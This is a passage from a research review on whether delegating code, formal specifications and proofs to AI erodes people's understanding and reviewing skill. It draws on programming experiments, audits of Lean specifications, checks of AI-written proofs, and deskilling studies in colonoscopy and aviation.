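| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
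| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The best score came from people who had AI write the code and then asked questions about it. This suggests that a reviewer can have AI write a specification and still understand it well. But the score comes from only two people, who may have been unusually able or curious. Nobody assigned developers to a pattern of AI use, so the table can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores.

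The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the average without AI. But the comparison favours them, because it sets the more engaged half of the AI group against everyone in the group without AI. The more engaged half of the people without AI might well have scored above 69%.

Perhaps more surprisingly, the four developers who kept asking the chatbot to check or repair their code took longest and learned least, judging by their scores. A reviewer who asks an AI system whether a specification is right, and then to correct any errors, works in much the same way. Here, too, the developers may have asked for so much help because they were struggling.

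### Two experiments that measured no loss

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2026), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, studied what people learn about an existing program. Fifteen graduate students each added two similar features to a sports website of 3,818 lines. They had 30 minutes for each feature, and worked without AI on the first and with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, on the second. Their code passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests with Copilot, up from 4.2 without it.

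After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the existing program, including which file or function to change to fix a fault and what would happen if a piece of code were removed. They scored 52% after working without Copilot and 48% after working with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The order of the two conditions makes this result hard to interpret. The students had spent half an hour with the same program before they used Copilot, which should have raised their second score. Copilot could therefore have reduced what they learned while the extra practice hid the loss. Tiredness, however, could have lowered the second score.

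The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. If students' two scores had a correlation of 0.5, which is typical for tests of this kind, the results would be compatible with anything from a loss of about 2.3 points out of 15 to a gain of about 1.1. That range includes a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, 0.74 standard deviations, which would be about 2.2 points on this test.

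*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, in which 21 students had to add user registration to an online shop with more than 200 files. Eleven could use ChatGPT and ten could use only the web. The students then sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without it. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 in favour of working without AI to 0.2 in favour of using it.

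In a second task, participants had to add a login without using AI or the web. Only three completed it, one who had used ChatGPT earlier and two who had not. The task was too hard to show much about what the others had learned.

### Three kinds of developer

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that people differ widely in ways the averages don't show. They sorted the students into three types. "Self-sufficient" developers can understand, plan and carry out a change alone. "Understanding-gated" developers understand and plan it themselves but may need AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers let AI direct the work from the start.

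| Type | People | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | 3 | 0.73 |
| Understanding-gated | 10 | 0.76 |
| AI-steered | 8 | 0.36 |

The gap between the last two rows is very large, but part of it comes from how the researchers defined the types. They sorted people after the experiment, using files that included the comprehension scores. For example, a good sketch of the system counted as a sign that someone was not AI-steered. People with low scores were therefore more likely to be put in the AI-steered group.

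Three of the eight AI-steered students had been in the group without AI, so using ChatGPT during the experiment can't have lowered their scores. They may have relied on AI so much in the past that they never learned to manage without it, or they may have been weaker programmers who turned to AI because they needed help. A single session can't separate these explanations.

### Knowledge of one's own code, a library or an existing program

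The five experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they measured different things.

| Experiment | What people had to know | Score with more AI help | Score with less or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | One method they had just produced | 80% of errors found | 88.5% |
| Balepur and colleagues | A small website they had just produced | about 67% of questions | about 84% |
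| Shen and Tamkin | A library they had just started using | about 50% of the quiz | about 67% |
| Qiao and colleagues | An existing program they had added to | 48% of the points | 52% (not significant) |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | An existing program they had added to | 59% of the points | 62% (no clear difference) |

People with more AI help did worse on questions about things they would have learned by writing the code. The experiments detected no loss when the questions were about an existing program. That makes sense, because somebody else had written nearly all of that program in both conditions, so people had to learn about it by reading. But the last two experiments were small enough to have missed a real loss, so this pattern is only a plausible reading of the evidence.

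If it holds, people lose more by delegating when more of the formal model is new. A person who has AI write a complete specification misses most of what they would have learned by writing it. Someone who has AI add one definition to a library of 5,600 lines misses much less, since writing that definition would have taught them little about the rest. They could easily overlook an error that depends on definitions elsewhere in the library, but they would probably have overlooked it even if they had written the new definition themselves.

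None of the five studies tested whether people notice their own mistakes or the AI's. Only Oertel and colleagues asked people to find errors in the code they had produced, and an experimenter had added those errors. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions used prepared examples, and Qiao and colleagues asked where a fault would be.

All five also tested people within a few hours. In the memory experiments, producing material gave a larger advantage after more than a day than it did immediately, so people who delegate could be further behind when they return to a specification weeks later. But people who write code themselves also forget it, and after long enough the two groups may know equally little about their code.

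## Tests and audits of people checking specifications and proofs

The programmers in these experiments looked at code that does one particular thing. A specification covers every behaviour that counts as correct, so its reader has to notice if any of them is unacceptable. A few studies have tested how well people do this. Other researchers have audited specifications that careful people had already approved, and counted the remaining errors. None of this work compares someone who wrote a specification with someone who reviewed an AI system's version, so it can show that people miss errors, but not whether delegation makes this worse.

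### Judging whether a rule guarantees a win

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to check rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each rule limited the routes blue could take and was written as a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true at which times. A rule was valid only if *every* route it allowed led to a win. Participants could answer that the rule was valid, that no route could satisfy it, or that it allowed a route on which blue would lose.

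Siu and colleagues quote this formula from earlier research to show what such rules can look like:

φ = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where

- φ₁ = G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
- φ₂ = G[473,490] (v_y ≥ 3.31)
- φ₃ = F[473,491] (y < 10.54)

G means "at every moment in this interval" and F means "at least once in this interval". The other symbols are "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then either v_y has to stay at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490, or y has to drop below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. ¬φ₁ means that z reaches 1.69 at least once, but it is easy to misread as "z stays at 1.69 or above". Someone who translates the formula correctly still has to work out whether the movements it allows are safe.

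Each participant judged 30 rules and earned 67 cents for each correct answer, which gave them some reason to try. On average, they got 45% right. Guessing at random would give 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants were much too ready to approve rules. They usually judged valid rules correctly, but they were usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. Suppose a rule requires blue to visit both the flag and home, in either order. A player who fetches the flag and carries it home obeys the rule, so the rule looks fine. But a player who passes through home first and then stops at the flag also obeys it, and never wins. To find that second route, a reader has to search for bad behaviour that the rule permits,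 just as a reader of the sorting specification has to think of a program that returns an empty list.

In signal detection terms, these participants had a high criterion, but that alone can't explain their average score of 45%. With equal numbers of valid and invalid rules, anyone whose sensitivity is above zero will answer more than half of the yes-or-no questions correctly, wherever they set their criterion. So either participants could hardly tell valid rules from invalid ones, or many of them rightly rejected a rule but chose the wrong reason, which counted as a mistake.

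The 13 participants who said they knew formal methods well were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Across all participants, confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Reviewers like these could not use their own doubts to decide which specifications to check again.

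Some participants saw a rule as a formula, and others saw it in English or as a decision tree. People liked the English version best, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Most participants were members of the public who had just learned the game and the notation, so an experienced Lean user reading a familiar kind of theorem would presumably do far better. The experiment is better evidence against the common claim that people can easily interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone except their own authors.

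### Translating into logic and out of it

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little tricky logic*, separately tested how well people read and write formulas in linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the language in the flag game. They ran four rounds with a total of 158 students and 29 researchers. Some questions gave a formula such as "not F(not x)" and asked for its meaning in English, which is "x is always true". Others gave an English sentence such as "x holds after one or more steps" and asked for a formula, in this case X(F(x)), where X means "in the next state". Writing just F(x) is a small mistake, because that formula also accepts x being true now and never again.

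People made the most errors when translating English into logic and tended to do well when translating logic into English. Researchers made errors similar to the students'. This is an argument for delegation, because if people read formulas more reliably than they write them, a team might end up with fewer errors by having an AI system write the formulas and a person read them.

However, a reviewer who has explained a formula must still compare the explanation with what the users need, and a loose paraphrase can hide a misunderstanding that a formula would have exposed. Groups can also miss mistakes. Greenman and colleagues began their research after two of them attended a talk on robot planning that opened with a short tutorial on this logic. The tutorial contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed it.

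Greenman and colleagues also showed people a formula and a sequence of states, and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found signs of the same tendency to approve. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, from a round in which the sequence did not satisfy the formula.

Older studies of Z, a language for specifying software, had similar results. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and colleagues found in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, particularly when a specification referred to familiar real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and short courses taught people to read the notation but not to interpret it correctly.

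Students in a specification course did better in Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014). They were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. Accuracy fell as the questions moved from what was written in the specification to what was missing from it. The same pattern appears in proofreading and spreadsheet checking.

If experience matters as much as Vinter's results suggest, a team that stops writing specifications could gradually get worse at interpreting them. But Vinter's participants could have gained their experience by reading specifications as well as writing them, so these studies can't show which of the two a team needs to keep doing.

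### Errors that careful teams left behind

Tests like these use strangers and artificial tasks, while audits show what happens when people who care about the result check their own team's work. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading pure mathematics journal into Lean by hand. The team, which included experts in several fields with experience of Lean, reviewed every statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing assumptions and departures from the original paper.

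They then had AI systems audit each file three times, twice with Claude Fable 5 and once with GPT-5.6 Sol. The audits found mistakes in the team's formal statements of 11 theorems (22%). In another 7 cases, the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption. One of these papers bounds a probability by an expression that includes the logarithm of ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and so is the bound, but the probability is positive. The paper needed to require ℓ to be at least 2. Mathematicians would regard nearly all of these gaps as trivial and fill them in without noticing, which may be why nobody had seen them.

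The statements were also relatively easy. Mathlib already contained every definition needed for 36 of the 50, so most of these errors probably did not come from long chains of new definitions like the 5,600 lines Buzzard describes.

The 78% figure is the share of theorems in which the audits found no mistake by the team. It isn't the share of errors that the team's own review caught, because many of those statements were probably right from the start. Calculating that share requires the number of faulty statements the human review had already corrected, which Browning and colleagues don't give. The review caught half of the faulty statements if it had corrected 11, and three-quarters if it had corrected 33.

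After correcting the mistakes, the team published the statements and invited proofs. By 2 October 2026, Lean had accepted proofs of 40 of the 50, so those 40 are true, though some could still be weaker than the original theorems. Nobody has found another misformalisation since the release.

FormalConjectures, a public collection mainly of unsolved problems written in Lean, gives an idea of how common such errors are on a larger scale. Browning and colleagues report that it had 3,604 statements on the same date and that its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of misformalisations, about one for every seven statements. The true share of faulty statements could be lower, because some may have needed several corrections, or higher, because some errors probably remain.

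Software can find some errors in formal statements by itself. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems used to test AI systems. They covered about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collection. The checks produced 4,833 findings, many of them only warnings. In 398 cases, the software certified a serious defect, for example by giving numbers that disprove the statement or by showing that its assumptions contradict each other.

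Many of the warnings concern peculiarities of Lean's arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A formula can therefore look exactly like the one in the textbook but mean something else. A program can detect this hazard without reference to the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found omissions, such as a Lean version that includes an inequality but leaves out the requirement to find the cases in which both sides are equal. The program can't detect this kind of omission, so a person or an AI system has to compare the two texts.

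### Half of a set of reference specifications

The highest error rate comes from CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. Researchers had used these specifications as the correct answers when testing AI systems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents write their own specification for each problem from its English description, then try to prove it equivalent to the human one. When the two differed, the agent had to argue which was wrong.

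In its first run, the strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, blamed the human specification for 66 problems, its own for 9 and both for 1. In another 22 cases, it judged both to be reasonable readings of an ambiguous description. An agent could easily be biased in favour of its own work, so Sosso and colleagues sent every finding from the combined runs to the people who created CLEVER. They agreed that 80 of their 161 specifications were arguably wrong.

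Other researchers had earlier tested the same specifications with automatically generated inputs and flagged only 18 of them, 16 because the conditions on the output were too weak. Trying to prove that two independently written specifications are equivalent seems to reveal far more problems, because any case that one covers and the other omits will block the proof.

The strongest agent produced a valid specification for up to 98.8% of the problems over several attempts, according to the agents' own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected. Even if that figure is somewhat too high, an AI system wrote these specifications much more reliably than the people had. A reviewer could therefore miss a larger share of the AI's errors and still approve fewer faulty specifications.

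### One reviewer and 300 AI-written specifications

The audit in *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the situation of someone who delegates formal modelling to AI. The team had AI systems write Lean specifications and programs for more than 3,000 programming exercises, and kept those that passed test cases and review by AI judges. One team member with Lean experience then checked 300 of them against the exercises' descriptions without AI help, and recorded an error only after finding a concrete case that exposed it.

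Each specification described a correct output twice, once in the most natural way and once in a form that a computer could run on test cases. AI agents separately tried to prove that both descriptions accept the same outputs. This is the same safeguard as defining "sorted" twice and proving that the definitions agree.

The review and the proof attempts together found errors in 14 of the 300 specifications:

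| Who found the error | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Only the human reviewer | 9 |
| Both the reviewer and a proof attempt | 3 |
| Only a proof attempt | 2 |

The safeguard missed nine errors that the reviewer found. The AI had misunderstood the exercise in the same way in both descriptions, so the descriptions agreed and the proof succeeded.

One of the two errors that the reviewer missed had this form:

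∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B

A person reads this as "for every i below n, A is true exactly when B is". Lean groups the symbols differently and parses it as "for every i, the statement 'if i is below n, then A' is true exactly when B is". If n = 3 and i = 10, the "if" statement is automatically true because 10 isn't below 3, so B must be true too. But if B describes the items of a three-item list, it will normally be false for i = 10, and the specification then rejects every possible output. Wang and colleagues note that the text reads correctly. Test cases had not exposed the error either, because the computer ran only the other description.

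The second error the reviewer missed involved a type of decimal arithmetic that Lean can't reason about, so no one could prove or disprove that the descriptions agree. Both errors have more to do with how Lean works than with what the exercise asks for. Someone who had written the first formula by hand could have made the same mistake, and would probably have read it back as what they meant to write.

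Wang and colleagues also trained two AI models to write specifications. Two reviewers checked 100 specifications that had passed the automatic tests, without knowing which model had written each one, and found errors in 10. In all 10, the model had described the output correctly but left out a restriction on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer fits into 32 bits. Random testing had missed these omissions because random inputs rarely come near such limits.

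The two reviewers each checked 60 specifications, including 20 that both checked. They agreed on all 20 and found the same 2 errors. They may have found every error, or they may have learned from the same checklist to look for the same things.

| Specifications | Who wrote them | Share with a known error |
|---|---|---|
| Research theorems (Browning and colleagues) | People, with review by people | 22% |
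| CLEVER (Sosso and colleagues) | People | 50% |
| Programming exercises (Wang and colleagues) | AI, after automatic filtering | 5% |
| Output of the two trained models (Wang and colleagues) | AI, after automatic filtering | 10% |

This table is a poor guide to whether people or AI systems write better specifications. The theorems were much harder to state than the exercises, each audit defined errors differently, and tests and AI judges had already removed many bad specifications from the last two rows. The table does suggest that some reviewers come across errors far more often than others. Someone checking CLEVER would come across an error in every second file, while the reviewer of the 300 exercises had to read about 21 on average to reach one of the known errors. The research on rare targets would predict that the second reviewer misses a larger share of the errors.

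### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Because two methods were used on the same 300 specifications, the number of errors both missed can be estimated by capture-recapture. Biologists use this technique to count fish. They mark the fish in a first catch, put them back and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Here the reviewer's 12 errors are the first catch and the 5 from the proof attempts are the second. The reviewer had found 3 of those 5, or 60%. If the reviewer found 60% of all the errors, then the total is

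12 × 5 / 3 = 20.

Since 14 are known, about 6 remain. On this estimate, a conscientious person with Lean experience, who was looking for errors and had no other way to judge each file, missed 8 of 20.

Review and proof attempts plainly violate the method's usual assumption that the two catches are independent, meaning that an error the reviewer found is just as likely as any other to turn up in a proof attempt. A proof attempt can expose an error only if the two descriptions disagree or Lean can't settle whether they agree, so it can't expose a misunderstanding that both descriptions share.

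That alone doesn't make the estimate wrong. Suppose the proof attempts found all 5 errors of the kind they can expose. The other errors are ones on which the descriptions agree, and the reviewer found 9 of those. If the reviewer found 60% of this group too, it contains 15 errors, and the total is again 20. The estimate depends on whether the errors that proof attempts expose are as easy for a person to see as the rest.

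The estimate of 6 remaining errors could be too high or too low. The formula that Lean groups in an unexpected way and a technical problem with decimal arithmetic are both unusually hard for a person to notice. If reviewers catch over 60% of more ordinary errors, fewer than 6 remain. But more than 6 could remain if the AI system and the reviewer share misconceptions about the exercises, because these would not change the counts of 9, 3 and 2.

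The numbers are also very small. If the reviewer had missed one more of the errors that the proof attempts found and caught one more of the others, so that the overlap was 2 instead of 3, the estimate would be 30. With an overlap of 4, it would be 15. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning against treating the reviewer's 12 out of 14 known errors (86%) as a catch rate, since most of those errors are known because the reviewer found them.

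### Proofs in ordinary mathematical language

AI systems also write many proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and then somebody has to check the steps as well as the statement.

Expert referees can find many errors when there are many to find. First Proof tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' current research. In its second round, two or three mathematicians refereed each AI-written proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of these proofs, and the referees had found 24 different errors in 13 of them. They had to say exactly what was wrong, so they could not do well just by being suspicious.

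Correct proofs tell us less about how well reviewers find errors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced on 1 August 2026. No confirmed error of substance remained in any of the main results. OpenAI had also released Lean proofs of all ten, so there was most likely little to find. But a careless reviewer would have reported the same thing, and nobody had planted errors to test whether these reviewers would notice them.

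The assessments also varied widely in depth. Three of the ten results had only one assessment. For a fourth, two reviewers found no error but disagreed about the written proof. One asked for minor changes, while the other thought several steps were too compressed for anyone to verify independently.

In an early audit, a reviewer objected that a formula about probabilities had the wrong sense. The argument was sound, but the software that extracted the text from a PDF had lost a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. Sienicki and Sienicki record that the objection was later withdrawn. False alarms like this have nothing to do with a reviewer's criterion or understanding of mathematics.

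In October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of 722 manuscripts. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. According to Xena, none of the three came with Lean code, although about 45% of all the manuscripts did. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another fourteen within days.

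Seventeen out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only the errors that somebody found and reported in the first few days. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built an AI system called OSVerify and applied it to 11 of OpenAI's preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, though the main conclusions held up after corrections. These papers were not a random sample, so the other manuscripts may be better or worse. The result still suggests that an early count of withdrawals is a poor guide to how many smaller errors remain in a large release that few people have had time to read.

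OSVerify separates two jobs that a reviewer normally does together. One part of the system goes through a proof at several levels of detail and proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each one is real and serious. The second job is much easier. Nie and colleagues tested a fairly weak AI model on research-level proofs and measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen bad item as worse than a randomly chosen good one. It did so 68% of the time when judging whole proofs and 90% of the time when judging specific proposed errors. Under the usual bell-curve model, those figures correspond to sensitivities of about 0.7 and 1.8.

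People, too, may well be better at recognising an error once it is pointed out than at finding it themselves. CLEVER's creators had missed 80 faulty specifications of their own but recognised the faults when somebody pointed them out. They clearly knew enough to understand the errors but had lacked a reason to look in the right place. A reviewer's ability to follow an explanation of an error is therefore weak evidence that they would have found it alone.

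More rounds of checking don't necessarily help if each round searches in the same way. OSVerify found a mistake in a paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake. According to Liu, OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, which had taken part in those rounds.

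## Workplace evidence on skill after long use of automation

Short trials can't show whether people who stop writing specifications gradually get worse at judging them. In medicine and aviation, researchers have tested experienced people without the automation they normally use. In software, most of the evidence so far comes from programmers' reports about their own work.

### Colonoscopies without AI

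In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, but the centres used it only on certain days, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

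Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and only four of them improved. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

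Because the study used real patients, it is better evidence about detection at work than a laboratory test would be. But its detection rate isn't a hit rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. The rate could fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have one. It also leaves out false alarms, so it can't separate doctors' sensitivity from their criterion.

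### Other explanations for the fall

The patient mix changed a little between the two periods. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but 15% of younger ones. But the share of men rose, and men have more adenomas. These shifts look too small to explain a six-point fall, which remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

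Doctors may also have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. This rise probably exaggerates the extra work, because the figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The figures leave out the screening work that these patients replaced. The suspension may have mattered more by changing who came in, if people who had been waiting were less likely to have an adenoma.

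In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their rate without AI before it was introduced. The doctors could have lost skill that AI only partly made up for, or some other change could have made adenomas rarer or harder to find. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation, and suggest that earlier randomised trials overstated AI's benefit because using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it.

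A much larger US trial, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies, largely avoids that problem by comparing facilities that had AI with those that did not. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, detection rates rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others. If AI normally helps this much, the low Polish figure with AI suggests that something besides the doctors' skill had changed, though the low figure could also be due to chance.

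The fall was also uneven. The five women doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have been about 26.4%. People who do unusually well in one period tend to do less well in the next, even if nothing has changed. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain why rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest.

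Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks a change of habits is possible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole lining of the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

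### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

If the cause is a habit, it should fade once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma, so only changes within a row of this table are comparable:

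| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The rate without AI did not change significantly in either Norwegian group. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary effect would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill.

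The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out some loss of skill. The experienced doctors' final rate could be from about 23% to 31%, so a fall of five percentage points remains possible. The doctors also practised without AI throughout the last phase, so the average could hide an early dip. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and gains from nearly two years of extra practice might have hidden some harm from AI.

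Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced got better. Ordinary learning over the three years could again have hidden a loss of skill from using AI.

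More worryingly, Henry and East (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that, in the same data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the equally large group with it. They suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors found them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. If Henry and East are right, the harm occurs while doctors are using the AI. Similarly, developers who started from GPT-4's code review tended to comment on the same places as that review.

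### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Macnamara and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers using a lot of automation. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and controlling the plane were rusty but largely intact. Their thinking had declined much more. They lost track of where the plane was and what they had to do next, failed to make planned changes to the route, and had trouble recognising and handling instrument failures.

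Long experience doesn't seem to protect even manual skill very well. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who had to fly a precise landing approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues also linked manual handling to recent flying. These are correlations, and pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways, such as enjoying it more or being better at it to begin with. Still, aviation regulators consider the risk serious enough to require some recent practice.

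None of these studies followed people who review formal models. Working out what a specification allows is almost entirely mental work, so it is more like the pilots' navigation than their handling of the controls. Gan and Gan also cite research showing that unused skills fade faster when they depend on thought and accuracy than when they are physical. However, a reviewer who works carefully through each specification still practises part of the skill, while one who only checks that Lean accepted the proof practises very little.

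Macnamara and colleagues warn that experts may not notice such a decline. Someone who has given up a task knows they are out of practice, but a surgeon who operates successfully with an AI assistant may never have to find out what they could do alone. Reviewers who approve one good specification after another could be in the same position, so their own assessment of their skill may be unreliable.

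### What programmers report about working with AI

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026), programmers rated 26 statements about their work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Mali and colleagues recruited the programmers between June and September 2026 by emailing computer science students at one US university and posting in online programming communities. They analysed answers from 48 people: 33 software engineers, 9 students and 6 researchers or educators.

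Twelve of the 26 ratings differed significantly. This table gives six of those, and one that hardly changed:

| Statement | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searches documentation or forums | 2.46 | 4.19 |
| Uses a debugger to go through code line by line | 2.69 | 3.92 |
| Has control over the design of the code | 3.38 | 4.54 |
| Loses track of what code is supposed to do | 3.73 | 2.85 |
| Reviews other developers' changes | 3.25 | 3.92 |
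| Breaks large problems into parts before coding | 3.67 | 4.23 |
| Finds and fixes bugs | 4.04 | 4.15 (not significant) |

Losing track of what code is for is consistent with the experiments in which people who delegated knew less about the program they had just produced. This concerns knowledge of particular code. General skill may also suffer later if people really do use debuggers less and break down fewer problems, because they would get less practice at finding out why something fails.

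The answers about reviewing are harder to interpret. Eighteen people gave a lower rating for work with AI, 30 gave the same rating and nobody gave a higher one. Mali and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust AI-written code more than code written by humans. But the statement mentioned only *other developers'* changes, so people who now spend hours reviewing the output of their own AI agents might also have given a lower rating.

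Surveys like this one record beliefs, which can be wrong. Nine people who had never programmed with AI, whom Mali and colleagues analysed separately, expected finding and fixing bugs to score 1.78 points lower with AI, whereas people who had used it put the difference at 0.10. Programmers with at least five years' experience reported larger differences between programming with and without AI than newer programmers did. The experienced programmers may have lost more by using AI, or they may remember programming without it too favourably. The survey did not define "programming with AI", which could mean anything from accepting suggested lines to directing several agents.

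### Practitioners' writing on code review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, drew on far more people. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, used an AI model to discard those that were not really about code review, and took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three copies of the model then read every text, labelled its claims and attached a quotation to each label. One copy looked for harm from AI, one for benefits and one for neither in particular, so that the labels would not reflect only one opinion. The researchers used these labels to build a theory of how AI affects code review, mostly by hand.

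According to the theory, people review less well if they spend less time writing code. One practitioner asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" The theory also includes the claim that careful reviewing itself builds reviewing skill. Together, these claims imply a vicious circle in which a large volume of AI-written code leads to shallower reviews, which leave people less able to review the next batch. But the second claim also implies that a reviewer who has time to read carefully could keep learning without writing much code. Some practitioners say that reviewing AI-written changes has made them better at spotting subtle bugs, and according to the theory, AI can also make reviewers more capable by helping them review.

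The three thousand texts do not amount to that many independent tests of these claims. People who write about AI online are often enthusiasts, critics or companies with something to sell, and many may be repeating what they have read. AI may also have written some of the texts. Agarwal and colleagues say that they propose a theory for others to test and have not validated it.

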